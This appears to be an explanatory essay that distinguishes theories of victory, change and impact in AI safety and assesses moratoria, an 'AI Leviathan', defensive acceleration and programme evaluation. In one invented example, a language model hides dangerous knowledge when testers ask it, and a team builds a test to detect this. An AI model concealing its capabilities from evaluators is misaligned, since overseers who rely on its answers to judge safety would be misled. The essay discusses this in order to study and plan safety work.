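# Theory of victory, theory of change and theory of impact in AI safety

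## Four ways of saying how AI safety work will help

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field who work on existential risk have to explain what their work will achieve long before anyone can check. They mainly do this with a theory of victory, a theory of change, a theory of impact or a plan. These differ in scope, from the future of the whole world to one team's schedule, and people who write about AI safety often mix up the terms.

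*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which is a risk of extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The second part includes futures in which people survive but can no longer change their situation, for instance under a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, focuses on three severe risks from powerful AI: systems whose aims differ from what their makers intended could take over, rivalry over AI could lead to war, and a small group could use AI to concentrate power in its own hands.

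Technical researchers working on these risks look for ways to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and for ways to find out when they do not. Some work in universities or non-profit institutes, others for companies that build the systems, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Policy groups advise governments and companies. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) orders policy work from research into which goals to pursue, through research into how to reach them, to drafting policies, lobbying for them, and finally carrying them out in government and companies. In January 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term. Funders, such as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, have to choose between requests for money that may have almost no common measure.

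Choosing AI safety work would be easier if people could see its results. A road-safety charity can count the crashes at a junction before and after it pays for new traffic lights, but people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have nothing to count. No AI catastrophe has happened, and if none ever does, the record will look the same whether their work prevented one or the danger was never real.

The field's own effect is even harder to establish. One reply to a question on an online forum, *What is the theory of change of the AI Safety field*, argues that the field makes a difference only if making AI safe is neither too easy nor too hard. If it is easy, developers will manage it anyway, and if it needs a massive effort by the whole of civilisation, the field will not have been enough. The writer thinks even a 0.1 per cent chance of making that difference is well worth having, and with stakes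 this large, an expected-value calculation supports that. But the same calculation would justify almost any project whose chance is above zero, so it doesn't help a funder choose between projects. For that, someone has to set out the steps by which a given piece of work would lower the risk.

### End states, outputs and outcomes

An end state is the lasting condition of the world that would count as success. If every AI developer signed a safety agreement, that would not be an end state, because any of them could break it a year later. One candidate is existential security, a state in which existential risk is negligible either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future with care. A worldwide halt to dangerous AI development that reliably held for a century might meet the second condition but not the first. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, opens a working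 note by naming existential security as the goal. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, uses the word "endgame" for an end state of this kind.

An output is what a project produces, such as a paper, a piece of software or a training course. An outcome is what changes in others because of it. ORS Impact (2017), a firm that evaluates programmes, describes outcomes as the changes that a programme's staff expect to see among individuals, families, communities, organisations or systems. It reserves the word "impact" for a larger, lasting good that is partly an aspiration. A paper on a new safety technique is an output, and if a developer reads it and trains its next model differently, that change is an outcome. A team can publish a hundred papers without changing what anybody does, but it will still find papers easier to report than outcomes because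 it controls what it produces.

In backchaining, a planner starts from the end state and asks what would have to happen just before it, then just before that, until they reach something a person could do now. Smallpox, for example, would be gone once the last chain of infection broke. To break it, health workers had to vaccinate the people around every remaining case, which required somebody to report each case quickly. A planner who reasoned this way would have funded a reporting system early on.

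Nobody has seen how AI development will turn out, so the links between safety work and a good outcome are guesses. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, calls backchaining the standard approach and describes another, which starts from what a particular actor can do and looks for good options among those actions. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future*, an essay for people in the field, recommends tracing the path from one's own work to a good future. It warns that sometimes there is no path, in which case it may be time to change projects.

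### The four accounts side by side

A theory of victory describes an end state for the whole field or the whole world, and how it could be reached. A theory of change explains why a programme's activities should lead step by step to its intended outcomes, and states the assumption behind each step. The related logic model is a table or diagram that lists the programme's inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. A theory of impact explains how the results of one line of research would reduce risk. A plan sets out who does what, in what order and with what resources, and what they do if a step fails.

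| | Theory of victory | Theory of change | Theory of impact | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose success does it describe? | The whole field's, or the world's | One programme's | One line of research's | That of the people it names |
| Where does the story end? | At an end state, such as existential security | At the programme's intended outcomes | At a reduction in risk | At a finished task, or a decision to stop |
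| Which causal steps must it cover? | Everything the end state depends on, whoever brings it about | Each step from activity to outcome, with its assumption | From a research result, through the people who use it, to lower risk | The order of tasks, the resources for each, and the fallback if one fails |
| Who has to act? | Everyone whose conduct matters, including states and rival developers | The programme's staff and the people they hope to influence | Researchers, then whoever uses their results | Named people or organisations, by given dates |
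| What would show it wrong? | A condition that nobody can bring about, or an end state that fails to arrive or last although every condition holds | A step that does not follow although the one before it happened | Results that nobody uses, or that people use without lowering the risk | A task that the named people cannot do with the time and money they have |

The last row matters a good deal in practice. People can see a plan fail within months and a theory of change fail within a few years. A theory of victory concerns a transition that will happen at most once, and by the time events refute the theory, it may be too late for anyone to use that knowledge. Critics therefore have to test it in advance, largely by argument. They can look for a condition that the theory needs but omits, or for one that contradicts what people already know about states, firms or machines.

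### How the terms run together

Writers on AI safety do not keep to these distinctions. Maas (2023), in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, reviews the vocabulary of people who work on governing highly capable AI, and finds 101 definitions of 69 terms for the AI systems alone. Maas does not try to settle which terms people should use. Under the heading "theories of change", one table lists terms that connect an immediate intervention with its eventual goal, including theory of impact, path to impact, theory of change, theory of victory and analytic frame. The definitions come from sources that meant quite different things by these terms.

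Clarke describes theories of victory as "complete stories about how humanity successfully navigates the transition" to a world with advanced AI. The description comes at the end of *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, in a list of other ways to sort the field, such as by type of intervention or geographic hub. Clarke gives no example there and doesn't say what makes a story complete, but it seems to have to cover all of humanity until the transition is over. The survey uses a separate label, "stories for impact", for the ways particular kinds of work might do good, so it already distinguished these from stories about the whole transition.

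The source for "theory of impact" is an essay by Dafoe that has the phrase in its title. This kind of theory has a much smaller scope. It explains how research on AI governance helps people make important decisions better, but not whether enough good decisions would add up to a safe world.

The term "path to impact" comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Identifying Plausible Paths to Impact and their Strategic Implications*, which grew out of an internal document from 2015. The Center uses it to mean a concrete intervention that its future staff would judge more valuable than further research, rather than the causal chain most readers would expect. Its candidates range from humane fish slaughter to founding an AI safety organisation. The definition leaves open why an intervention would work. The goal also differs, because the Center's mission is to find the best interventions for reducing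 suffering. One candidate is to make AI systems fail in less harmful ways if they escape human control. The Center could count that as a success even in a world that would be a defeat in Clarke's "complete stories".

Theory of change is both the heading over the group and one of the entries under it, which reflects how loosely people use the phrase. Evaluators of ordinary programmes have the same problem. A slide by ORS Impact groups it with "logic model", "outcome map", "theory of action", "impact model" and "log frame". Stein-Perlman defines an analytic frame as a conceptual orientation that brings out some aspects of an issue, including what to pay attention to and what to ignore. It involves no causal claim. Stein-Perlman lists making a plan, setting intermediate goals and considering theories of victory as separate items among ten frames.

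Maas also proposes the term "strategic approach" for a cluster of views made up of shared assumptions about the problem, a theory of victory with its impact story, a reading of history, and a set of intermediate goals that give rise to near-term interventions. The term is useful for describing a school of thought, but it combines a story about the whole world with a list of things to do next, and a reader who accepts both may not notice whether anyone has argued for the connection between them.

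Writers outside the literature reviews also use these terms loosely. The forum question *What is the theory of change of the AI Safety field* is about an entire field. One person replied that this is important to ask about a given project but may have no single answer for everyone. Another reply describes one of the few "paths to victory" its writer can see, in which a weak AI system that cannot improve itself helps researchers solve the harder problem of making a strong one safe. Delaney and colleagues use "strategic visions" in their title and "pathways to victory" in their subtitle. A BlueDot Impact note compares a theory of victory with a strategy, and its writer wonders whether the former is less action-oriented. Convergence Analysis would presumably disagree, since it wants a theory of victory to include a strategy that holds up across a range of futures.

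### An invented request for money

To illustrate the differences, suppose a team of five asks a funder for a year of funding to build a test that detects when a language model conceals what it knows. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and it learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Developers find out what a model can do partly by asking it. If a model knows how to make a dangerous pathogen but acts ignorant when a tester asks, the developer may release it believing it is harmless.

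Stated as a theory of victory, the claim is that humanity reaches existential security because developers everywhere stop releasing systems whose knowledge and aims they cannot check, governments hold them to this, and nobody builds such systems in secret. Reliable detection of concealment is one condition among many, and the five people and their year of work are not part of the theory.

The theory of change sets out the programme's steps. The grant pays for salaries and computing time. The team builds the test and shows that it works on models the team has trained to hide facts. Developers then adopt the test, and hold back or repair the models that fail. Each step depends on an assumption. For example, the test must also work on models that learned to hide facts without being deliberately trained to, and a developer must be willing to delay a product because of a bad result.

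The theory of impact is about research on detecting concealment in general, whoever does it. Better detection lets developers and regulators trust their other safety tests, which leads to fewer dangerous releases and lowers the risk. This could hold even if the team's own test failed, as long as other researchers learned something from the failure. The theory of change could also come true while the theory of impact proved false. Developers might adopt the test and fix every model that failed it, but the risk might not fall because the dangerous model came from someone who never ran the test.

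The plan assigns tasks and dates to the team's five members. Two spend January to April training models that hide facts. Two more build the test and have it running on those models by August. The fifth asks developers for access to unreleased models, and if none has agreed by June, the team uses models that anyone can download. If the test misses more than half of the hidden facts in August, the team stops building and spends the remaining months writing up why. A funder could check this progress each month, but the team could meet every deadline and still reach December with no developer who wants the test.

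## Theory of victory: how the whole field would succeed

The term "theory of victory" comes from military strategy, where it means a description of the conditions that would count as winning a war and, in outline, how to bring them about. Writers on AI safety use it to mean a description of the end state they want and, in outline, how to reach it.

### Which outcomes count as victory

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, initially defined a theory of victory as an account of what people must have done to reach the best 5 per cent of possible outcomes, or the best 1 or 0.1 per cent. For climate change, the writer imagined carbon-free energy becoming so abundant that the market for fossil fuels collapses, with enough spare power to remove carbon from the air. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, replied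 that he used the term for any outcome in which people succeed, whether those outcomes make up the best 5 per cent or the best 20. His theory of victory for climate change covered a larger share of outcomes than his theory for AI, because he thought success with AI was less likely. The writer accepted this and changed the definition.

The correction matters most when the odds are very bad or very good. Suppose only one future in 200 avoids an AI catastrophe. The best 5 per cent is then ten futures in 200, and nine of those are catastrophes, so somebody using the original definition could describe a less severe catastrophe as a victory. If four futures in five go well, the same definition leaves out most of the victories, and people using it would hold out for a splendid future when an ordinary safe one would do. Under Muehlhauser's definition, they have to decide what success is before they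 ask how likely it is.

The writer also found AI harder to think about than climate change. Everybody who wants to limit warming agrees that a better battery helps, but people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about whether almost any action would help. Some replies avoided this problem by stopping at aims that are reasonable for a programme but don't describe a world that is safe from AI. One person's plans began with understanding alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and ended with alignment as a large branch of computer science. Another described a thriving community of software developers for charitable projects.

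### Convergence Analysis's criteria

In 2024 Convergence Analysis published the most explicit account of what a theory of victory for AI governance should contain. In that account, the theory has two parts, an endgame and a strategy for reaching it.

The group says the endgame must provide existential security, with an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, and must keep humanity's options open. A world government that prevented every AI catastrophe by freezing society might be secure, but nobody could correct its mistakes. The group would prefer a state in which people have time to work out what relationship they want with AI. People need not flourish in this state, but they must still be able to.

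The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to immediately and voluntarily stop work on advanced systems. It must also be prescriptive, meaning it gives people something to do.

Finally, the theory as a whole must be robust, meaning that it meets the other criteria in every plausible scenario. Scenarios differ in things nobody yet knows, such as how soon very powerful AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve and how hard it will be to make safe. One strategy is unlikely to suit them all, so the group expects a robust theory to give different endgames or routes for different scenarios.

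A plan that says what to do in every scenario is a lot to ask for, because five unknowns with three possible values each already give 243 scenarios. Such a plan is also useless to people who can't tell which scenario they are in. For example, a government could follow the instruction "build it carefully if alignment is easy, and halt if it is hard" only if it had a reliable way to find out how hard alignment is before it was too late to halt.

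Convergence Analysis thinks working out a theory of victory is worthwhile because a single goal is easier to pursue than a list of disasters to avoid. It compares this to chess, where beginners often do better to learn one sound arrangement of pieces than to memorise each opening trap. Tackling the dangers of AI one at a time can also make one worse while reducing another. For instance, putting all advanced AI development under one government makes it harder for terrorists to get the technology but easier for that government to seize lasting power.

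### Why a small yearly risk is not security

Convergence Analysis insists on negligible risk because small risks add up over time. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe would therefore be about 63 per cent within a century and about 95 per cent within three.

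When the yearly risk is constant, the expected time to failure is one divided by that risk. A yearly risk of 1 per cent gives a hundred years, which is too short for the group's standard. A risk of 0.1 per cent gives a thousand years, which seems to meet it, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first century is still nearly 10 per cent. Few people would call that negligible, so the group's numerical standard looks too lenient.

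If the yearly risk instead starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the total never exceeds about 9.5 per cent, however long humanity lasts. One reader of the group's work doubted that the risk has to keep falling, since a constant rate would do if it were low enough. A yearly risk of one in a million does add up to only about 1 per cent over ten thousand years. The reader thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting the rate that low. The reply was that nuclear risk may have been acceptable after the Soviet Union collapsed, but only if it kept falling, and it didn't.

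This arithmetic leaves out the risk of catastrophe on the way to the end state. A rush to build powerful AI might carry a one-in-five chance of catastrophe but, if it succeeded, end the risk for good, which would make its end state perfectly secure. Convergence Analysis has no separate criterion for how dangerous a strategy is to carry out, so a critic has to raise that danger under plausibility or compare the strategy with a safer one.

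### A moratorium on dangerous AI

Convergence Analysis tests its criteria on three candidate theories of victory without choosing between them. One is a moratorium, in which countries cooperate to indefinitely prevent AI development beyond some threshold. If it holds, it is secure because nobody builds the dangerous systems. It also keeps options open, since people could still use weaker AI and could lift the ban once they had strong safeguards.

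Achieving a moratorium is the hard part, because states want advanced AI before their rivals have it, and even a state without rivals would want the medical and economic benefits. Convergence Analysis finds the historical record mixed. Since the Cold War, countries have largely stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, except to North Korea, but have had less success giving up the weapons they already had. Convergence Analysis still judges a moratorium plausible.

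Critics argue that a moratorium can't last because each state does better by defecting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) tests this argument with game theory and concludes that a moratorium is not necessarily against a state's self-interest. Whether it is depends on factors such as the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the states are.

As an invented example, suppose two rival states each value winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, an AI catastrophe at −1,000 and a mutual halt at 0. They are equally likely to win if both race, and the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one races or both do. If that chance is 5 per cent, a state that races while its rival halts can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45, so it gains by defecting. At 20 per cent it can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120, so it would rather keep to the halt. But if its rival is already racing,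 then at 20 per cent it can expect −200 from racing and −280 from halting, so it races too. Each state will halt only if it trusts the other to halt, so both need a way to check. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* states that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", though with signs of change.

Checking usually means monitoring compute, the computing power and specialised chips that AI needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Technical Governance Team at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives three reasons: training an advanced system takes many chips, large numbers of chips are hard to hide, and only a few companies make them. Inspectors could therefore enforce a moratorium by limiting what happens in large data centres.

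Such a moratorium would weaken even if every country kept to it, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed halves every year. A system that takes 10,000 chips today would take about ten in a decade, and inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss it. So limits on data centres alone are not a secure end state.

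There are several ways to repair the proposal. In an essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on training compute that moves down as algorithms improve. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a plan that combines strict compute limits with a ban on the relevant algorithmic research, tight security inside AI companies and limits on releasing the most capable models. One reader of Convergence Analysis's essay thought a permanent moratorium would eventually have to cover every home computer and smartphone, making it far more intrusive and harder to win support for, but that control of data centres might be enough for ten or twenty years if people used the time for alignment research.

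The MIRI team is less sure that the problem keeps getting worse. Useful ideas may become harder to find, and people who want to evade the ban may lack the chips to test their ideas. Nobody knows how far algorithms can improve, but the ban will work for only a limited time unless they stop improving or someone controls them. A theory of victory can therefore include a moratorium on data centres only as a way to buy time, and it has to explain how people would use that time.

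### An AI Leviathan

Another of Convergence Analysis's candidates is an "AI Leviathan", named after the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's philosophy. It would be a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, with the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first state or company to build very powerful AI could set it up alone, or several could agree to set it up together.

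The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed something similar for nuclear weapons soon after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He wanted the United States to use its temporary monopoly to insist that other countries disarm, by war if necessary, and then to place the bomb under an international authority. Albert Einstein thought a preventive war would leave western Europe in ruins and force the victors to police the Soviet Union for generations.

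A Leviathan that worked would be secure and would solve the problem of enforcing a moratorium. But it would do badly at keeping options open, because if its builders made a mistake, there might be nobody strong enough to correct it. The economist Samuel Hammond has argued for a "bounded" Leviathan that humans can still control, but whoever controlled it could misuse it or switch off its enforcement.

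A Leviathan also depends on someone having solved alignment first, so it isn't robust. Convergence Analysis proposes that a Leviathan isn't worth trying if the chance that the first very powerful AI has bad goals exceeds the chance that an ordinary moratorium succeeds. That seems to be the wrong comparison. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of bad goals and the moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of success. Under this rule, the Leviathan isn't worth trying, although it could succeed up to 70 per cent of the time. If failure is equally disastrous either way, one should compare the two chances of success. If a failed moratorium would leave people with other things to try, that is a reason to favour the moratorium somewhat.

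Convergence Analysis considers this strategy prescriptive because it calls for someone to develop well-controlled AI and use it for enforcement, but admits that the strategy is underspecified. It leaves open who should build the Leviathan, when the Leviathan should receive its powers and how to make it represent humanity as a whole.

### Defensive acceleration

The remaining candidate, defensive acceleration, leaves power spread among many actors. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the term in 2023. People would speed up protective technologies, such as better cybersecurity and pandemic defences, and hold back those that mainly help attackers. Victory means that defence stays ahead of attack indefinitely. No technology would be permanently off limits, because people could develop a dangerous one once they had defences against it.

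Convergence Analysis suggests that governments could fund research into defensive technology, reward companies that do the same and ban some offensive technologies. But companies left to themselves will build what sells, and it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more. If the strategy requires countries to hold back offensive AI together, it faces the same problem as a moratorium. The group suspects that defensive acceleration would work better alongside another theory of victory than alone.

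The MIRI team is more pessimistic. Defence has to work in every important domain, since excellent cybersecurity would not make up for an engineered pandemic that nobody could contain. The team expects some weapons, above all biological ones, to remain much easier to use than to stop. Once dangerous AI has spread widely, threats of retaliation won't deter a terrorist who is willing to die. Defences might still be worth funding because they reduce harm in almost any future, but that doesn't show they would make the world safe by themselves.

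### Deterrence and luck

Convergence Analysis denies that nuclear deterrence gives existential security, because it depends on leaders being rational enough to fear retaliation. This is a hard case because deterrence seems to have worked, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the length of the peace is weak evidence that deterrence is secure. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, there would still have been about a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945. The record is therefore consistent with both a secure arrangement and one that has a 63 per cent chance of failing every century.

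An AI version of deterrence would have a few powerful states or companies keep the peace by threatening one another. A reader suggested this to Convergence Analysis, and another replied that each side would still be racing to build more intelligent systems, so the balance would last a few years at most. The MIRI team discusses a version in which countries threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks dangerous. It would be stable only if each country could see what its rivals were doing and stop them before they gained a decisive lead. Repeated sabotage might stop working as countries repaired the weaknesses that earlier attacks exposed. Even if the balance lasted, the countries could still build a system that none of them could control.

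Getting lucky also fails as a theory of victory, in this case because it gives nobody anything to do. Convergence Analysis imagines an unforeseen technical barrier that stops AI development for good. That outcome could be secure and leave people free to choose their future, and it would count as a victory by Muehlhauser's definition.

A theory of victory can depend partly on luck. For example, someone might propose that governments let careful developers proceed if alignment turns out to be easy. Nobody can make alignment easy, but people can study how hard it is and prepare for either answer. Such a theory depends heavily on alignment being easy, so whoever proposes it ought to say how likely they think that is and what they would do if alignment turned out to be hard.

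### How each scenario would end

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the MIRI team, considers four scenarios for the coming years. For each one, it asks what has to be true beforehand, what the main difficulties are, how people could reduce them (including by switching to another strategy) and "What is a successful end-state for the scenario?"

In the team's preferred scenario, countries build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and then use it to impose a long halt. In a US national project, the American government races to build AI far beyond human ability and uses it to dominate other countries. "Light touch" is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies lead and governments intervene little. The fourth scenario is the threat of sabotage. The table gives the team's risk ratings and a question that each scenario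 leaves unanswered about how it ends.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in | What is unsettled about the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | How development resumes safely, if it does |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High | How dominance turns into a stable world without tyranny |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium | Which of several endings follows, and whether alignment is easy enough for any of them |
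| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Whether the threats stay credible as technology changes |

These ratings are judgements based mainly on the team's general description of each scenario. The team thinks that if superintelligence is built soon, humans will lose control by default, and a reader who expects alignment to be easy would lower several entries in the loss-of-control column. The ratings also assume that a halt happens. The team concedes that there isn't enough political will for one, so it mainly asks countries to preserve the option.

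The favoured scenario also lacks a worked-out ending, and the team lists "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. People would lift the halt once they were justifiably confident that advanced AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe, but the field has no theoretical roadmap for reaching that confidence. Until then the halt would have to survive changes of government, and the team says it needs to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. It would also have to avoid giving an authoritarian regime control of the world's computing power. The team leaves most of what happens during the halt to the people living through it, which is reasonable because they will know more. But by Convergence Analysis's criteria, the halt is only part of a theory of victory until somebody describes the state that follows.

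For the national project, the team asks how the world would reach a state with "no significant year-on-year risk of human extinction". This is the question behind the 1 per cent calculation. A country could win the race, but its advantage might keep the world safe for only a few years. The team also asks how little interference in other countries would be enough to keep such a world stable, and how to prevent the winner from imposing its values permanently.

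The light-touch scenario has three possible endings. One country could gain a decisive military advantage and take control of AI development, democracies could build defences good enough to make other people's AI harmless, or the United States and China could agree to monitor each other while they slowly build more capable systems. The team thinks all three require alignment to be relatively easy, and finds the mutual monitoring ending especially unclear because the two countries would eventually build superintelligence anyway.

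### What a theory of victory leaves out

A theory of victory can describe the end state in detail but leave unclear who should act next. Convergence Analysis asks for a prescriptive strategy that points to a kind of action, such as governments funding defensive research, but doesn't ask for a named ministry, a budget or a date. The MIRI team goes further by listing about 400 research questions and marking some as best suited to governments or AI developers, but it says many are still one or two steps away from a well-defined project. It also says that plans for an off switch lack a concrete goal, and calls for a detailed design.

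A funder also can't work out what one project adds from a theory of victory alone. Suppose a moratorium needs a reliable way to track chips, and ten groups are already working on it. An eleventh can cite the same theory with as much justification, but its value depends on whether the other ten would succeed without it, and the funder has to look at the groups to find that out.

A theory of victory helps show when two projects are working against each other. A project that helps a cautious company get ahead of its rivals may bring a Leviathan closer and make a moratorium harder. One reader of Convergence Analysis's essay thought that much work on defensive acceleration harmed the prospects of a Leviathan, and wanted people to drop it for now. When no theory is clearly best, Convergence Analysis recommends work that serves several, such as raising public awareness of the risks or strengthening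 organisations that work on AI governance. If there is little work of that kind, it suggests committing to one theory or a few compatible ones. Because there are many theories (Delaney and colleagues compare nine strategic visions), a project that claims to serve a theory of victory should say which one.

### Whether there is anything to study

One commenter on Convergence Analysis's essay rejected the whole approach, arguing that strategists develop theories of victory by studying what went wrong in earlier wars, and that AI has no earlier wars to study. The commenter said the group's theories were just a few strategies that nobody had thought through.

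There is no record from which to estimate how often a transition to advanced AI goes well, but some parts of theories of victory have precedents. For a halt, the MIRI team points to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out substances that damage the ozone layer, and to the international ban on biological weapons. Precedents for verification and sabotage include the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance missions over one another's territory, and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, respectively. The team says none of these is a close match for a halt. Countries that gave up a technology often gave up modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before anyone has to stop. The infrastructure for dangerous AI also has many harmless uses, which makes violations harder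 to spot.

The reader also argued that the United States could never have kept its nuclear monopoly, because Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the laboratory at Los Alamos. The reply was that the Soviet Union still needed several years to build a bomb, and that Russell's proposal relied on coercion during those years, not on keeping the secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. This shows how briefly a lead can last, which matters for a theory that relies on one country staying ahead in AI. An AI lead might be shorter still, since a thief who copies a trained model has the finished product, while a spy with bomb designs still needs uranium or plutonium. The MIRI team judges that AI projects' security is far too weak to keep out a determined state.

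History can expose a weak step in a theory of victory, but it can't supply the odds that the whole theory will succeed. It is least useful for judging the risk of losing control of AI. Convergence Analysis notes that some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated beforehand that it wouldn't, but nobody yet knows how to do an equivalent calculation for a superintelligent AI.

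## Theory of change and logic model: how a programme is meant to work

A programme is easier to test than a theory of victory because people can run it more than once. A charity can follow thirty students through a course, see what they are doing a year later, and change the course for the next thirty. Evaluators have worked on how to do this since the 1960s, mostly for programmes in health, education and poverty relief. AI safety organisations have borrowed two of their tools, the logic model and the theory of change.

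### Where the tools come from

The logic model began as a management aid. Around 1970 the US Agency for International Development started asking project staff to fill in a "logical framework", a table of a project's inputs, outputs, purpose and goal. Joseph Wholey, an American evaluator, used similar diagrams in the 1970s to decide whether a programme was clear enough to be worth evaluating. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation, a large American grantmaker, then spread the idea among charities with its *Logic Model Development Guide*, first published in 1998. The guide describes a logic model as a series of if-then statements: if we have these resources, we can carry out these activities; if we carry them out, we will produce these outputs, and so on. It suggests expecting short-term outcomes within one to three years, longer-term ones within four to six, and impact within about seven to ten.

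Theories of change owe much to Carol Weiss, who taught evaluation at Harvard. Weiss argued in a 1972 textbook that evaluators should study both a programme's goal and the steps leading to it. The idea found its main use in the 1990s, when the Aspen Institute, an American non-profit, brought together people who ran and studied "comprehensive community initiatives". Each initiative tried to improve housing, schools, jobs and health services in a poor neighbourhood at once. Evaluators could hardly run an experiment on them, because there were few neighbourhoods, no two were alike, and the plans changed as residents joined in. In a 1995 book from the Aspen Institute, Weiss proposed that evaluators write down the theory behind an initiative and check along the way whether each step happened. Writing down the theory brought out beliefs that the people in charge had seldom stated, such as that a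 limited sum of money would be enough to make a difference. James Connell and Anne Kubisch, who also worked with the Aspen group, later said that a good theory of change should be plausible, doable and testable.

A logic model and a theory of change can cover the same stages, but only the theory of change has to include reasons why each stage should lead to the next. Weiss illustrated the difference with counselling on contraception. If pregnancies fall after the counselling, it may be because clients learned new facts, or because they gained the confidence to insist on contraception with a partner. The logic model is the same either way: counsellors, sessions, clients counselled, fewer pregnancies. But the two explanations lead to different decisions. If clients only lacked facts, a leaflet might work as well and cost much less.

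You can't tell from the label which of these a document contains. The Kellogg guide describes one type of logic model that includes reasons, and many charities draw boxes and arrows without explaining the arrows and call the result a theory of change.

### Implementation failure and theory failure

Weiss's textbook distinguishes two ways for a programme to miss its goal. In an implementation failure, staff didn't carry out the programme, or carried out so little of it that it had no chance to work. In a theory failure, they carried it out but the expected effect didn't follow.

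World Bank evaluators found an example of theory failure in a nutrition project in Bangladesh that began in 1995. Much of the project involved advising mothers on how to feed their children. Project workers gave the advice and many mothers learned from it, but child malnutrition fell by much less than the planners had hoped. Howard White, who worked on the evaluation, pointed out that in many households the men did the shopping and the mother-in-law ran the kitchen. The planners had assumed that whoever received the advice would also decide what the children ate. A logic model leading from "mothers advised" to "children better fed" would have looked sensible despite this mistaken assumption.

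After an implementation failure, it makes sense to run the programme again properly, because nobody has yet found out whether the idea works, but after a theory failure, doing the same thing more diligently is a waste of money. An evaluator who measures only the final result can't tell which failure has happened, so somebody also has to record what staff delivered.

A programme can also meet its target even though its theory is false, because the result would have happened anyway. A job-training scheme that admits only people who are about to find work will report excellent employment figures. This is the main problem with the evidence on AI safety training.

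### How evaluators test a theory of change

The theory predicts a sequence of steps, so an evaluator can check them in order and stop at the first one that didn't happen. If students learned nothing from a course, there is no need to ask whether what they learned got them jobs. Writing the steps out also shows how much has to go right for the programme to work. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, all five will happen only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

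Finding that every step happened doesn't show that the programme caused them. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis for cases where nobody can run an experiment. The evaluator first specifies the causal question, then sets out the theory of change and the risks to it, including other possible explanations for the result. After gathering the existing evidence for each link, the evaluator writes a "contribution story", a reasoned case that the programme made a difference. The evaluator then looks for the story's weakest points, gathers new evidence on them and revises the story. Mayne thought it reasonable to conclude that a programme had contributed if its theory was plausible, staff had carried out the activities, the evidence confirmed the expected chain of results, and the evaluator had accounted for other influences.

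The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Thomas Cook, an American methodologist, argued in 2000 that evaluators who study a programme's theory without a comparison group can't rule out that the whole chain would have unfolded without the programme. Cook didn't object to theories of change themselves. A comparison group shows how much difference a programme made, and a theory of change helps explain why, so evaluators should use both when they can.

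Other critics object to how people use the diagrams. Craig Valters, who studied development agencies in the 2010s, found that theories of change served partly to help staff learn and partly to persuade donors, and that these purposes conflicted. Donors want a confident story, so staff have little reason to highlight doubtful assumptions, and nobody may look at the diagram again once the grant arrives. Patricia Rogers, an Australian evaluator, warned that a neat line of boxes misrepresents programmes in which results feed back into activities, or in which several organisations have to succeed together. Both criticisms apply to AI safety, where most organisations depend on a few funders and no organisation could make AI safe alone.

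### An invented fellowship

Suppose a charity runs a ten-week fellowship for people who want to become AI safety researchers. It takes 30 fellows and costs $60,000 per fellow, including staff and offices. It is smaller than MATS, a real programme that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors. The autumn 2026 MATS programme offers each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The charity's logic model might look like this.

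| Stage | What the charity lists |
|---|---|
| Inputs | $1.8 million, 15 mentors, an office |
| Activities | Choose 30 fellows from 600 applicants; give them ten weeks of supervised research |
| Outputs | 27 fellows finish; they write 18 papers |
| Outcomes | 18 fellows work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later |
| Impact | Lower existential risk from AI |

Suppose the charity meets every target in the table. It can then report that two-thirds of the people who finished now work in the field, at a cost of $100,000 each, and a funder might well renew the grant.

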